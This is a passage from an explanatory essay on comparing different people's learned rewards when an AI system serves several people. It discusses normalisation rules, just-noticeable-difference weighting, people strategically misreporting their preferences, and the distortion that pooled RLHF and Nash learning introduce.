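An analyst could borrow the canonical form and give everyone's canonical rewards the same standard deviation. Shaping would no longer affect the weights, but the rewards assigned to impossible steps would. For example, the formula's averages include a month in which Zurcher installs a new engine and finds it already worn, and no behaviour could reveal his reward for that. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) warns that EPIC evaluates learned rewards outside the data they were learned from, where they can be inaccurate. *STARC* (2023) proves that no measure of this type is sound, meaning that a small distance doesn't guarantee a small loss relative to the gap between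 the best and worst policies. Normalising by that gap avoids the impossible steps, because no policy takes them.

### Which outcomes count

Even if we knew everyone's rewards perfectly, the scale would depend on which outcomes we include. Suppose the robot could also throw out Ana's plants, which nobody wants and which would be worth −10 to her and 0 to Ben. Ana's range is now 20, so under the zero–one rule the laundry is worth only half a point to her. The roast dinner's total rises to 1.5 while laundry and dishes stays at 1.1, so the robot cooks.

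The variance rule also depends on how many times we list each outcome. If we list three versions of the roast dinner that differ only in the colour of the plates, the standard deviations change, and laundry and dishes wins by 2.35 to 2.26. Duplicates are easy to create by accident when the list consists of policies. Two of Zurcher's four simple policies never replace a worn engine, so they behave identically if his engine is already worn at the start. The standard deviation of his returns is 7.5 if we count both policies and 8.5 if we count only one, but the range is 20 either way. Armstrong considers the zero–one rule the crudest of the set, but finds that it does best on formal tests like this one. Irrelevant information, such as the colour of the ink in a proposal, can also change the variance but doesn't affect the zero–one rule.

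One way to choose the list is to include only the options on offer in each decision. When there are two options, the zero–one rule gives everyone who isn't indifferent a 1 for the option they prefer and a 0 for the other. This amounts to a majority vote, and majority preferences can form a cycle. Suppose Ana ranks the chores laundry, dishes, windows, Ben ranks them dishes, windows, laundry, and Cem ranks them windows, laundry, dishes. Laundry beats dishes, dishes beat windows, and windows beat laundry, each by two to one. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove that every statistical rule leads to cycles if we recalculate the scale for each decision. They prefer one scale for all the decisions that someone might face, with more weight on likelier ones.

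A very broad list has the opposite problem. Suppose Ana and Ben have the same rewards for everything the robot can do, with a range of 10, but Ben also wants there to be life on Mars, which would be worth 990 to him. His range is then 1,000, so the zero–one rule gives his everyday concerns a hundredth of the weight of Ana's because of something nobody can change.

Mars doesn't affect the gap between the best and worst policies, because it adds the same amount to every policy's return. But a scale set by this gap depends on what the robot can do. Each time the robot learns to do something Ana would hate more than anything it can do now, the gap widens and everything else she cares about counts for less.

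These rules can also reward dishonesty, as Armstrong points out. In the original table, Ben could pretend to be no happier with laundry and dishes than with laundry and windows. That would lower the zero–one total for laundry and dishes from 1.1 to 1, tying it with the roast dinner he wants.

### Hausman's argument

People also differ in how much they care. The worst plan for the evening might mildly disappoint Ana and ruin Ben's week, but the zero–one rule gives them both a range of 1, and the variance rule gives them the same standard deviation. Fleurbaey and Zuber note in *Fair Utilitarianism* that zero–one scales have appeared many times and been criticized almost as often.

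The philosopher Daniel Hausman defended the rule in 1995, as a step toward a conclusion that its supporters may not like. According to an AI-written summary that Hausman has called accurate, *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* takes literally the popular theory that a person's well-being is the extent to which the world satisfies their preferences. Under this theory, utility only describes where an outcome lies in a person's ranking. If Ana and Ben each have the outcome they rank highest, both have all their preferences satisfied. To say that Ben is better off, we would have to appeal to something other than preferences, such as pleasure, which is not what matters under this theory. Likewise, if each has the outcome they rank lowest, neither has any preference satisfied, so neither is better off than the other.

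This requires utilities to have an upper and a lower limit, and gambles to fix the positions in between. The zero–one rule is then the only correct way to compare Ana and Ben, and the argument for it does not rely on fairness. The scale covers everything a person has ever conceived of, not just the available options. Hausman concedes that this makes people who are good at imagining bliss worse off.

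Hausman rejects the theory that well-being is preference satisfaction, rather than concluding that we should use the rule. The rule's comparisons conflict with what almost everyone believes about who is better off, and morality can't do without such comparisons. One objection to his argument imagines chemists who set the freezing point of every liquid to 0 and its boiling point to 1. At 20°C, water is at 0.2 and ethanol at about 0.7, but the ethanol isn't hotter. Hausman replies that it is hotter if "hot" means closer to boiling, and that the chemists need a better concept of hotness, just as we need a better concept of well-being.

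Sevilla (2009) points out in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being, the evaluative attitudes, and type correspondence* that the zero–one rule would count two people who both have their favourite outcome as equally well off, even if we could read their minds and see that one is depressed and the other happy. Vasco Grilo, who published the summary of Hausman's paper in 2026, dislikes the rule because he thinks it implies that a bacterium going from its worst to its best state matters as much as a person doing so. Weintraub responds in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons: A Critical Note* that Hausman fails to show that the zero–one rule is the only way to compare preferences, and that requiring comparisons to be ethically acceptable would also threaten other plausible theories of well-being.

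Hausman's argument is useful mainly as a warning about using the zero–one rule in a program that learns from behaviour. The rule gives the program a scale if well-being is only preference satisfaction, but if well-being is anything more, the program can't use it to tell whether the evening's plans matter more to Ana or to Ben.

### Equal say

We can defend these rules without claiming that they measure well-being. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest that their purpose may be to give everyone an equal say. Otherwise, a person with much stronger preferences than everyone else would dominate every decision, which may be unfair even if the preferences really are that strong. On this view, giving an easygoing person the same influence as a passionate one is no more objectionable than giving them one vote each.

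Requiring equal say doesn't determine which rule to use. Amartya Sen pointed out that setting each person's worst option to 0 and making their utilities add up to 1 is just as symmetrical as the zero–one rule. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues try to improve on this by measuring how far each person is from being indifferent. With four outcomes, a person's rewards are a point in four-dimensional space, and an indifferent person's point lies on the line where all four numbers are equal. The straight-line distance to that line is proportional to the standard deviation, so making these distances equal for everyone gives the variance rule. If we instead measure distance by the largest difference in any coordinate, it is half the range, and we get the zero–one rule.

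Their second argument draws on voting theory and considers how much someone could expect to gain, by their own standards, from a very slight increase in their weight in the decision. Making this gain equal for everyone leads to the variance rule again. Counting only how often the extra weight would change the decision, and not how much the change would matter, leads to a different rule, which equalises the average difference between two randomly chosen outcomes. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues favour the variance rule because it follows from the most natural version of each argument. Armstrong, who worked on the problem with them, found no rule clearly better than the others in every way.

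### Scale as a convention

Perhaps we can set a scale by convention instead of discovering it. List (2002), in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, compares the problem to translation. The philosopher W. V. Quine argued that different ways of translating a language can fit everything its speakers say and do. People still translate successfully all the time, because long-standing conventions settle which translation to use. List argues that we can similarly settle comparisons of utility by deciding that certain situations have the same moral significance for everyone, or by assuming a fixed link between utility and something observable.

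*Accommodation dynamics for comparing utilities with others* (Narens and Skyrms, 2018) models how two people might arrive at such a convention. Suppose Ana and Ben each have a number for how much the distance between Ben's worst and best outcomes counts relative to the same distance for Ana. The zero–one rule sets this number to 1, but in the model it can be any positive number. When they disagree about who should do the dishes, they discuss how much each of them minds, and both adjust their numbers. Narens and Skyrms prove that Ana and Ben will converge on a single number if the gap between their numbers always shrinks, by an amount that depends continuously on its size.

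Where they settle depends on who compromises more. If Ana starts at 1 and Ben at 4, and in each round Ana moves an eighth of the way towards Ben while he moves a quarter of the way towards her, they settle on 2. If they swap these rates, they settle on 3. Both may come to believe they have discovered a fact about how much Ben cares, though the model contains no such fact. Narens and Skyrms's result is a theorem rather than an experimental finding, and they acknowledge that one person could exploit the other's goodwill by refusing to move.

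With more than two people, the conventions can contradict each other. Suppose Ana and Ben agree to multiply his utilities by 2 to convert them to hers, and Ana and Cem agree to multiply hers by 2 to convert them to his. To be consistent, Ben and Cem must then use a factor of 4 to convert Ben's utilities to Cem's, but they may have settled on 3 if they negotiated separately. All three have to talk together to notice the problem. Agreeing is easier if Cem joins after Ana and Ben have set a scale, because the group then only has to choose the factor that converts Cem's utilities to that scale.

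## Choice noise as a common unit between people

Programs that learn the rewards of several people usually assume that everyone has the same temperature. Fixing the temperature for one person only sets the scale of the learned rewards, but giving several people the same temperature is a convention for comparing them. Ana, Ben and Cem would have to negotiate a convention like this, but a programmer can adopt one without noticing.

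### Counting just noticeable differences

A *just noticeable difference* (JND) is the smallest difference in value that a person detects with a set probability, usually 75%. Someone who picks the better of two options 75% of the time has odds of 3 to 1, so for a Boltzmann-rational person

β × JND = ln 3, which gives JND = ln 3/β ≈ 1.1/β.

A person with β = 1 has a JND of 1.1, and a noisier person with β = 0.2 has a JND of 5.5. An example in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) shows the same connection. If a simulated person answers a comparison correctly 90% of the time and we double their temperature, they answer it correctly only 75% of the time. The difference in value stays the same, but it goes from two JNDs to one.

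Choices determine only R/λ, which equals βR. A program that assumes β = 1 for everyone therefore learns each person's reward multiplied by that person's true β. When it adds up their expected returns, it maximises

β₁G₁ + β₂G₂ + … = ln 3 × (G₁/JND₁ + G₂/JND₂ + …).

The factor ln 3 is the same for everyone, so it doesn't affect any decision. The program weights each person by the inverse of their JND, which means it counts JNDs and treats everyone's as equally important. Choosing another threshold wouldn't change this, because it would scale everyone's JND by the same factor. At 90%, for example, everyone's JND is twice as large.

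The economist Francis Edgeworth had already proposed this unit in *The Hedonical Calculus* (1879): "Just-perceivable increments of pleasure, of all pleasures for all persons, are equateable." By this measure, one person's pleasure is worth as much as the pleasures of ten people if it contains ten times as many increments as each of theirs. Edgeworth reprinted the essay in *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), where he called the equality of these increments "a first principle incapable of proof". He compared it to the rule in probability theory that treats cases as equally likely if we can't tell them apart.

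Edgeworth was counting increments of felt pleasure, whereas the program's JNDs are differences that show up in choices. So even if we accept his principle, it doesn't directly support the program's convention.

### Argenziano and Gilboa's theorem

More than a century later, Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, derived Edgeworth's proposal from an assumption about choices. They start from a model that Luce (1956) introduced in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, in which people can't tell similar options apart. Nobody can taste a single grain of sugar in a cup of coffee, so a person is indifferent between n grains and n + 1 grains for every n. If indifference were transitive, they would also be indifferent between no sugar and a whole bowl.

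In Luce's model, a person prefers x to y exactly when

u(x) − u(y) > δ,

where u is the person's utility and δ is their JND. Preferences of this kind are called a *semiorder*. They contain more information than a ranking, because we can count how many steps of size δ separate two options. If x is between four and five steps above y, and y is between one and two steps above z, every utility function that fits the person's choices with the same δ agrees on this. Multiplying both u and δ by ten changes no choice, so the scale of u is still free, just as it is for a noisy chooser. Only u/δ has a fixed size, and Argenziano and Gilboa use it to compare people.

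They assume that society's preferences are also a semiorder, with a welfare function u₀ and a threshold δ₀. Their main axiom, *Consistency*, is about changes to one person's bundle of goods that leave everyone else's bundle exactly as it was. It requires society to prefer such a change if, and only if, that person prefers it. From this, together with some technical conditions, they prove that

u₀ = constant + (δ₀/δ₁)u₁ + (δ₀/δ₂)u₂ + …

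for any set of outcomes in which each person's utilities differ by whole numbers of JNDs.

Suppose Ana's utility rises by slightly more than one JND and nothing else changes. She prefers the change, so society does too, and u₀ must rise by more than δ₀. If her utility rises by exactly one JND, she has no preference, so society has none, and u₀ rises by at most δ₀. Since u₀ changes continuously, a one-JND gain for Ana must raise u₀ by exactly δ₀. The same argument applies to Ben. If Ana gains three JNDs and Ben loses two, we can make these changes one JND at a time, so u₀ rises by 3δ₀ − 2δ₀ = δ₀.

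The "if" half of Consistency requires society to prefer what Ana prefers when nobody else is affected, which few people would dispute. By itself, it implies only that each JND is worth at least δ₀. It would still allow one of Ana's JNDs to be worth δ₀ and one of Ben's 5δ₀, or the value of Ana's gain to depend on how well off Ben is. The "only if" half, which requires society to be indifferent whenever Ana is, rules out both possibilities, making welfare a sum and setting the weights. Argenziano and Gilboa defend it by saying that if a difference is too small for the one person it affects, it is too small for society. They acknowledge that this implicitly compares different people's JNDs, and they summarise the axiom as "one person, one jnd".

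They also argue that the resulting weights agree with common moral judgements. A disabled driver may notice every extra hundred metres between the car and the shop, while another driver may not, so the disabled driver should get the nearer parking space. The first dollar of daily spending makes a very noticeable difference to a starving person, but someone who already spends $500 a day is unlikely to notice one more. This supports taxing the rich more heavily, without a separate assumption about how much money matters to each person.

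A program that adds up exact numbers doesn't satisfy the "only if" half, because it ranks any improvement as better, however small. For a society that ranks outcomes this way, Argenziano and Gilboa suggest replacing that half with the assumption that it doesn't matter whose bundle improves by one JND. But this assumes, rather than derives, that everyone's JNDs count equally. Alexandrie (2023), in *Two impossibility results for social choice under individual indifference intransitivity*, calls the assumption a very strong condition that is unlikely to appeal to people who aren't utilitarians.

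### Ng's majority axiom

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng had derived the same sum in 1975 from a different axiom. If at least half of the people prefer x to y and nobody prefers y to x, then x is better for society. (There is an extra condition when the number of people is odd.)

Adding a fourth person, Dana, to Ana, Ben and Cem shows how this leads to equal weights. Suppose Ana and Ben each gain exactly one JND, the most they can gain without noticing, while Cem and Dana each lose one. If the gains were slightly larger, Ana and Ben would notice them but Cem and Dana still wouldn't notice their losses, so society would be better off. If the losses were slightly larger instead, society would be worse off. At exactly one JND each, welfare must therefore stay the same. Now suppose Ana and Cem each gain one JND while Ben and Dana each lose one. Welfare again stays the same. After both changes, Ana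 has gained two JNDs, Dana has lost two, and Ben and Cem are back where they started. A JND gained by Ana must therefore count as much toward welfare as a JND lost by Dana.

Argenziano and Gilboa find this axiom harder to accept than their own. Because it counts people, it seems to assume addition from the start, and it lets society take a cent from someone who doesn't notice to give it to someone who does. In a 2024 reply, Ng points out that the axiom doesn't support taking an unnoticed cent from everyone to make one person rich, because only one person would notice a gain. With just two people, the axiom does support the transfer, but the transfer also raises the sum in Argenziano and Gilboa's theorem. Argenziano and Gilboa call their result "weighted" utilitarianism and Ng calls his "unweighted", but the names differ only because Ng measures utility in JNDs from the start.

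Ng himself objects that Consistency works only if people care about nothing except their own private goods. If Ana's bundle includes cigarettes, Ben may have to breathe the smoke. He may also envy her new car, or be glad that she has it. The axiom doesn't cover public goods or the weather either. Most of what a household robot does affects everyone in the home, so Consistency applies directly to few of its decisions. Ng suggests holding other people's utility levels fixed instead of their bundles. The proof still works, but ordinary purchase data are then no longer enough. He thinks market data are usually too coarse to show JNDs even for private goods, so we may need experiments.

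Ng would also avoid measuring just-noticeable differences (JNDs) for each policy. Suppose a project gives the rich $8 million and costs the poor $5 million. Ng would accept it because he would count a dollar equally whoever receives it. He would then raise taxes on the rich by $7 million and payments to the poor by $6 million, leaving both groups $1 million better off. This leaves the comparison of utilities to whoever decides how much to redistribute. A household robot can't use taxes to compensate Ben when its choice favours Ana, though it might do him a favour later.

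### Two impossibility theorems

Alexandrie proves that Consistency conflicts with other axioms that supporters of JNDs have accepted. The first theorem combines it with *Indifference Agglomeration*. Under this axiom, if society is indifferent to a change in Ana's bundle alone and to a change in Ben's alone, it must also be indifferent to both together. The second theorem combines Consistency with Ng's majority axiom. In both cases, if people's indifferences aren't transitive, no social preferences satisfy the two axioms, even if society's indifferences are also allowed to be intransitive.

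Argenziano and Gilboa's sum shows where the conflicts come from. Suppose society's threshold is one JND and the sum also holds for fractions of a JND.

| Change for Ana | Change for Ben | Change in the sum | Society's verdict | Axiom it violates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.6 | +0.6 | +1.2 | Prefers the change, though it is indifferent to either part alone | Indifference Agglomeration |
| +1.1 | −0.9 | +0.2 | Indifferent, though half the people notice a gain and nobody notices a loss | Majority axiom |

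The second theorem is a problem for Ng because he accepts his own axiom and also Consistency for people who care only about their own bundles. His repaired version doesn't avoid the problem, because Alexandrie's results extend to it.

A program that adds up exact numbers avoids both conflicts by dropping the "only if" half of Consistency. Its designers can still use Ng's axiom to justify equal weights, but they must then accept that a loss one person doesn't notice can never outweigh a gain that another person does notice. Whether that is plausible depends on why the first person doesn't notice the loss.

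### Stakes or noise

Suppose the robot has time for either Ana's favourite plan or Ben's. When Ana chooses between the plans herself, she picks her favourite 88% of the time, so her log-odds are about 2. Ben picks his 62% of the time, so his are about 0.5. We divide each person's log-odds by β to find how much they have at stake.

| β (Ana, Ben) | At stake for Ana | At stake for Ben | Plan with the higher sum |
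|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 2 | 0.5 | Ana's |
| 2, 0.5 | 1 | 1 | Tie |
| 2, 0.2 | 1 | 2.5 | Ben's |

With equal temperatures, Ana has four times as much at stake as Ben. In the last row she has less at stake than he does, although both make the same choices as before. Her JND in that row is 0.55 and his is 5.5. Under Ng's axiom, a change that gives her 0.6 and takes 5 from him would therefore count as an improvement, because only she would notice the change.

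A follower of Edgeworth can reply that the numbers in the last row mean nothing until we have a unit for comparing Ana and Ben, and that the JND is that unit. Ana then has 1.8 JNDs at stake and Ben has 0.46, and there is nothing else to find out. This reply is consistent, but it gives odd results when we compare one person at different times. Suppose Ben picks his favourite plan 88% of the time when rested and 62% of the time when tired. If we count JNDs, the plan matters four times as much to him when he is rested. It seems more likely that it matters equally and that he is less attentive when tired. Likewise, the slippery controls in Ghosal and colleagues' calibration study would have made people's JNDs larger without changing what they wanted.

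In recent models of how people answer questions, noise depends on many things other than stakes. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) multiplies the difference in reward by a factor that depends on how hard it is to look into each question. If the factor is zero, the answer gives no information about the difference, however large it is. Someone who answers at random may therefore have a lot at stake but no time to read both options.

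*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) gives a person a separate β for each feature of a task, with a low β for features they overlooked when they first demonstrated the task. A program that used a single β could infer that they don't care about a feature they forgot. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) lets the noise depend on information about the person who gives the feedback. It calls the resulting multiplier the person's rationality, but the multiplier could equally well describe how much the person cares.

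A disability can raise or lower a person's weight. In Argenziano and Gilboa's example, a driver who finds walking difficult has more JNDs between two parking spaces and so gets more weight. But a person whose hands shake may press the wrong button more often and so get less weight in every decision. If Ben's remote control selects the wrong plan 30% of the time whatever is at stake, he can never reach the 75% threshold, so no difference is large enough to count as even one JND for him.

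### The wine connoisseur

Counting just-noticeable differences (JNDs) can seem unfair even when they measure a real difference in how much people enjoy something. Argenziano and Gilboa imagine giving one exquisite and one ordinary bottle of wine to two people, a connoisseur and a non-connoisseur. The connoisseur finds more JNDs between the wines, so the sum of the two people's utilities, measured in JNDs, is highest if the connoisseur gets the better bottle. But the connoisseur may have developed this taste only by being rich enough to drink good wine for years.

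Argenziano and Gilboa reply that the example feels unfair because we believe the other person could learn to appreciate good wine, and they add a second period to their model to allow for this. Suppose there are two excellent bottles every year. The connoisseur gains 6 JNDs from the first and 3 from the second. The other person gains only 1 from their first bottle, but 5 from a bottle in a later year if they have had one before. Giving both bottles to the connoisseur produces 9 JNDs every year. Sharing them produces 7 in the first year and 11 in every later year, so the two totals are equal after two years and sharing is ahead from then on. They describe the result as having two "jnd-producing engines" instead of one.

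This justifies giving the novice a share only if they learn enough, and soon enough. Someone who never acquires the taste gets no excellent wine, and in the last year before the supply runs out there is no reason to teach anyone. The reply also doesn't help people who choose noisily because they are tired or their hands shake, since drinking more wine won't make them choose more consistently.

Edgeworth accepted unequal shares and concluded that "the more capable of pleasure shall have more means and more pleasure", except in a famine, when shares should be nearly equal. He warned that, until scientists could measure pleasure, people should not be too quick to apply the principle that everyone counts for one. He also suggested that people with more capacity for happiness might get extra votes. He had no such measurements, but he found a utilitarian basis for the privileges of birth, talent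 and "the male sex" in what he called supposed differences of capacity. He treated everyone's JNDs as equal, but this didn't keep prejudice out of his views about how many JNDs each person has. A program that estimates JNDs from choices doesn't need such guesses, but it may still give a group less weight if its members have had less practice with the interface.

### Acting as if you care more

People who know that consistent choices earn them more weight can choose more consistently on purpose. If Ben takes care to pick his favourite plan 98% of the time instead of 62%, his log-odds rise from 0.5 to about 4, and his rewards count eight times as much. He can gain this weight just by being careful, whereas under the zero–one rule he would have to misrepresent how he ranks some outcomes or how far apart they are.

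People can also gain by demonstrating things they don't want. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies robots that watch several people demonstrate what they want and then act on behalf of all of them. It uses Allan Gibbard's theorem about voting to show that if the robot's actions matter much more to people than their own demonstrations do, and each person has a best way to behave whatever the others do, then the robot must either let one person decide or consider only two outcomes. If chance plays a role, the robot can also use a lottery over rules of roughly these two kinds.

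Fickinger and colleagues tested this on a simulated 5 × 6 grid with three features, such as different kinds of terrain. Two simulated people each demonstrated one path of 40 steps. The robot used maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning to find a single reward that explained both paths, then followed the best policy for that reward. The first person was always honest. The second valued the features at 0.9, 1 and 0, and a solver searched for the path that would benefit them most. Honesty was best for the second person when the first valued only the first feature. But when the first person valued only the third feature, which was worth nothing to the second, the solver found a dishonest path that was better for the second person.

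The trick works because this kind of learning makes the robot's average use of each feature match the average in the demonstrations. Suppose Ben wants the robot to spend 30 of its 40 steps near the window, and Ana demonstrates 20. If Ben honestly demonstrates 30, the robot will average 25, but if he demonstrates 40, it will average 30, as he wants. A second paper by Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020), shows that a computer can find the best such exaggeration quickly, so the difficulty of the calculation won't prevent people from exaggerating.

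Fickinger and colleagues compare this to Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Within 24 hours, pranksters had taught it to make racist remarks, partly by feeding it extreme examples. They argue that this wouldn't have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, because offensive messages would have had consequences for the people who wrote them.

The proposed remedy is therefore to learn from behaviour that matters to people in its own right. Let w be the weight a person gives to the consequences of their own demonstration, relative to what the robot does later. Suppose the person makes a single choice and their rewards are whole numbers from 0 to M. Choosing anything but their favourite immediately loses them at least 1 unit of reward, which is multiplied by w, and influencing the robot can gain them at most M, so honesty is always best if w is greater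 than M. A smaller w also helps. In a vote with three people and three options, someone has a reason to take the other votes into account in a third of the possible sets of rewards if w is 0, but in only a ninth if w is 1. On the grid, the second person became honest once w exceeded 100, and the total reward from the robot's policy then rose significantly.

Even honest demonstrations may not reveal the best compromise. Fickinger and colleagues give an example with three options that are worth 0.6, 0.4 and 0 to one person and 0, 0.4 and 0.6 to another. The middle option has the highest total, 0.8 against 0.6 for each of the others, but neither person would demonstrate it. Noisy choices could show that both people find the middle option nearly as good as their favourite, but whether it has the highest total depends on how we compare their scales.

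*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to people who compare outcomes. Each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features, and the program tries to maximise the average of everyone's rewards. A dishonest person answers as if they had different weights, such as their true weights multiplied by ten. The paper's Bradley–Terry model has no separate temperature, so the program can't distinguish someone who exaggerates in this way from someone whose honest answers are unusually consistent. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a single dishonest person can make an existing method's policy almost arbitrarily bad, for example by pretending to care intensely about a feature that matters to nobody.

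With k people, any method that completely prevents such manipulation achieves at most 1/k of the highest possible average reward in the worst case. This is because, by Gibbard's theorem and a related one, such a method has to follow one person or choose between two fixed options, and everyone else may want something different.

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a compromise that uses the median. If Ana, Ben and Cem give a feature weights of 1, 2 and 3, both the mean and the median are 2. If Cem answers as if his weight were 30, the mean rises to 11 but the median stays at 2. They prove that a cautious version of this rule leaves people little to gain from lying and approaches the best policy as the numbers of people and answers grow. Both results require that the answers cover enough situations and that the possible policies meet some further conditions. But with only three people, the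 median stays at 2 even if Cem's weight really is 30.

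## One reward model fitted to many people's comparisons

So far, the program has learned a separate reward for each person and then added the rewards up. Companies that train language models usually skip the first step and fit a single reward to everyone's answers. In the standard method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), engineers take people's comparisons between pairs of replies and fit a reward model, which gives every reply a score r, by minimising the sum over all answers of

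log(1 + exp(−[r(chosen reply) − r(rejected reply)])).

This is how one would fit the Bradley–Terry model to a single person with β = 1. The engineers then train the language model to produce high-scoring replies, with a penalty for departing too far from its original behaviour.

Most people contribute only a few answers. A January 2024 dataset from LM Arena, a public website that ranks language models with the same kind of fit, contains 240,000 votes from 90,000 users. That is an average of fewer than three votes per user (Aiyer and Shao, 2026, *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*).

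### How a pooled fit weights people

Suppose every user has β = 5. A quarter of them gain 1 if they get reply x instead of reply y, and the other three quarters lose 0.3. The average change is 0.25 × 1 − 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.025, so x is slightly better on average. Users in the first group choose x 99.3% of the time and users in the second choose it 18.2% of the time, so x wins

0.25 × 99.3% + 0.75 × 18.2% = 38.5%

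of the comparisons. The pooled fit treats these answers as coming from one person who prefers y, and training then favours y.

A user can move the win rate away from 50% by at most 50 percentage points, however much they care. Users in the first group have more than three times as much at stake as the others, but each moves the win rate only about one and a half times as far (49 points against 32). In effect, the fit gives a unit of utility a little more than twice as much weight for someone in the majority as for someone in the minority. The size of this effect depends on β. With β = 1, x wins 50.2% of the comparisons and the pooled fit gets the right answer. With a very large β, nobody makes mistakes, x wins 25%, and the result is a majority vote.

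Separate fits with a common temperature gave Ana, whose log-odds were 2, four times the weight of Ben, whose log-odds were 0.5. In a pooled fit she has only about three times his influence, and becoming more consistent would gain her little. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, prove a general version of this for rewards that are weighted sums of features, when the differences between the two replies follow a normal distribution. The pooled fit then recovers a weighted average of people's utilities, up to scale, with a smaller weight per unit of utility for people with stronger preferences. For the most decided people, this weight falls in inverse proportion to the strength of their preferences, so their total influence levels off instead of disappearing. Someone whose typical log-odds are 10 has about twice the influence they would have if those log-odds were 1.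 Aouad and colleagues therefore overstate the effect when they write that the fit ignores the most decided people in the limit.

With more than two replies, a pooled fit ranks them as an old voting rule would, as Halpern and colleagues explain. The rule uses each reply's *Borda score*, the probability that it wins against a randomly chosen reply. If every reply can have its own reward r, the best fit predicts each reply's share of wins exactly, because otherwise raising or lowering that reply's r would improve the fit. A higher r always means a higher predicted share, so the fitted rewards rank the replies by their Borda scores. The ranking can therefore depend on which other replies people happened to see, including how many paraphrases of the same answer were among them. Many companies also replace the answers to each comparison with the majority's choice before fitting, which discards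 the information in the win rates about how strongly people feel.

Real reward models have to generalise to new replies, so they can't set each reply's score independently. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a pooled fit with this restriction can rank one reply above another even when everyone prefers the second. The second reply then has the higher weighted sum of people's rewards whatever the weights, so the error doesn't come from how the fit compares people.

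### How much average utility training can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss by a method's *distortion*:

distortion = (highest possible average utility) / (average utility under the method's policy),

for the worst possible population and with unlimited data. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that users may get only half of what they could have had. Gölz and colleagues assume that all utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone has the same β, which they call the temperature.

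No method can guarantee a distortion of 1 if each user answers only one question. If everyone instead lost 0.094 from x, x would still win 38.5% of the comparisons at β = 5, but y would be better on average. With one answer per user, the data look the same for this population and the one above. Such pairs of populations exist for any curved relationship between utility gaps and choice probabilities.

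To find out how bad this can get, Gölz and colleagues construct a population in which every reply wins exactly half of its comparisons. A minority wants only reply a, and the majority slightly prefers every other reply to a. The example below uses β = 5.

| Users | Share | Utility of a | Utility of each other reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | 19.9% | 1 | 0 |
| Majority | 80.1% | 0 | 0.1 |
| **Average** | | 0.199 | 0.080 |

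A minority user has ten times as much at stake as a majority user but moves the win rate only four times as far, so the two groups cancel out when the majority is four times as large. Every comparison is then equally likely to go either way, so the answers can't be used to identify reply a. With many replies, any method will probably pick one of the others and get 0.080 instead of 0.199.

In general, let ε be the small utility that the majority gets from the other replies, σ the logistic function, and q the minority's share. The win rates are all one half when

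q × [σ(β) − ½] = (1 − q) × [σ(βε) − ½].

Reply a has an average utility of q and the others have (1 − q)ε, so the ratio is

q / [(1 − q)ε] = [σ(βε) − ½] / (ε[σ(β) − ½]).

As ε shrinks, [σ(βε) − ½]/ε approaches β/4, because the slope of the logistic function at zero is ¼. The ratio therefore approaches

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β),

which is about 1.1 for β = 1, 2.5 for β = 5 and 5 for β = 10. With many replies, no method can guarantee a lower distortion than this.

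If each user answers several questions, a method could detect that the people who choose reply a over one alternative also tend to choose it over the others. But the bound still applies to most familiar voting rules. Raising the majority's 0.1 very slightly makes reply a lose narrowly to every other reply, and these rules rarely or never pick an option that loses to all the others.

### Standard training and Nash learning

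*Nash learning from human feedback* achieves the best possible distortion without fitting a reward. It looks for a policy whose replies win at least half of their comparisons against the replies of any other policy. The policy may have to mix several replies, because majorities can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

The proof uses the shape of the logistic curve. A user's effect on the win rate is at most β/4 per unit of utility, for tiny gaps, and at least σ(β) − ½ per unit, for a gap of 1. If x wins at least half of its comparisons with y, then the people who prefer x must outweigh the people who prefer y, even if the former have the largest effect per unit and the latter the smallest. This requires

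(β/4) × (average utility of x) ≥ [σ(β) − ½] × (average utility of y).

So y can be better by at most a factor of (β/4)/[σ(β) − ½], which matches the lower bound. The same argument works when x and y are policies and y is the best one available.

Nash learning can still pick the wrong reply. In the first example it also picks y, which wins 61.5% of the comparisons. But if each user gets 0 utility from the reply they like less, the average utility is 0.25 for x and 0.225 for y, so picking y loses only a tenth of the possible utility.

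RLHF has a weaker guarantee. If the language model may drift as far as necessary from its original behaviour, the formulas of Gölz and colleagues put the distortion of RLHF between about 3.5 and 6.4 at β = 5. If the drift is limited, the distortion can grow exponentially with β. Suppose β = 10 and there are three replies, with these utilities:

| Users | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,200 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
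| Everyone else | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |

Nearly everyone likes c best, and nearly all the comparisons involve c. Both a and b almost always lose to c, but b wins slightly more often than a because a few people love it, so b scores higher. If the original language model hardly ever produces c, limited training can't make c common, and the choice is between a and b. RLHF chooses b, whose average utility is about 220 times lower than a's. Nash learning compares a and b directly and chooses a, which beats b 73% of the time.

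The distortion of RLHF has no upper limit for any β if the two replies in each comparison are not drawn independently. LM Arena's pairs are not drawn independently, because it shows new and highly ranked models more often. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular alternative that trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model, has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis.

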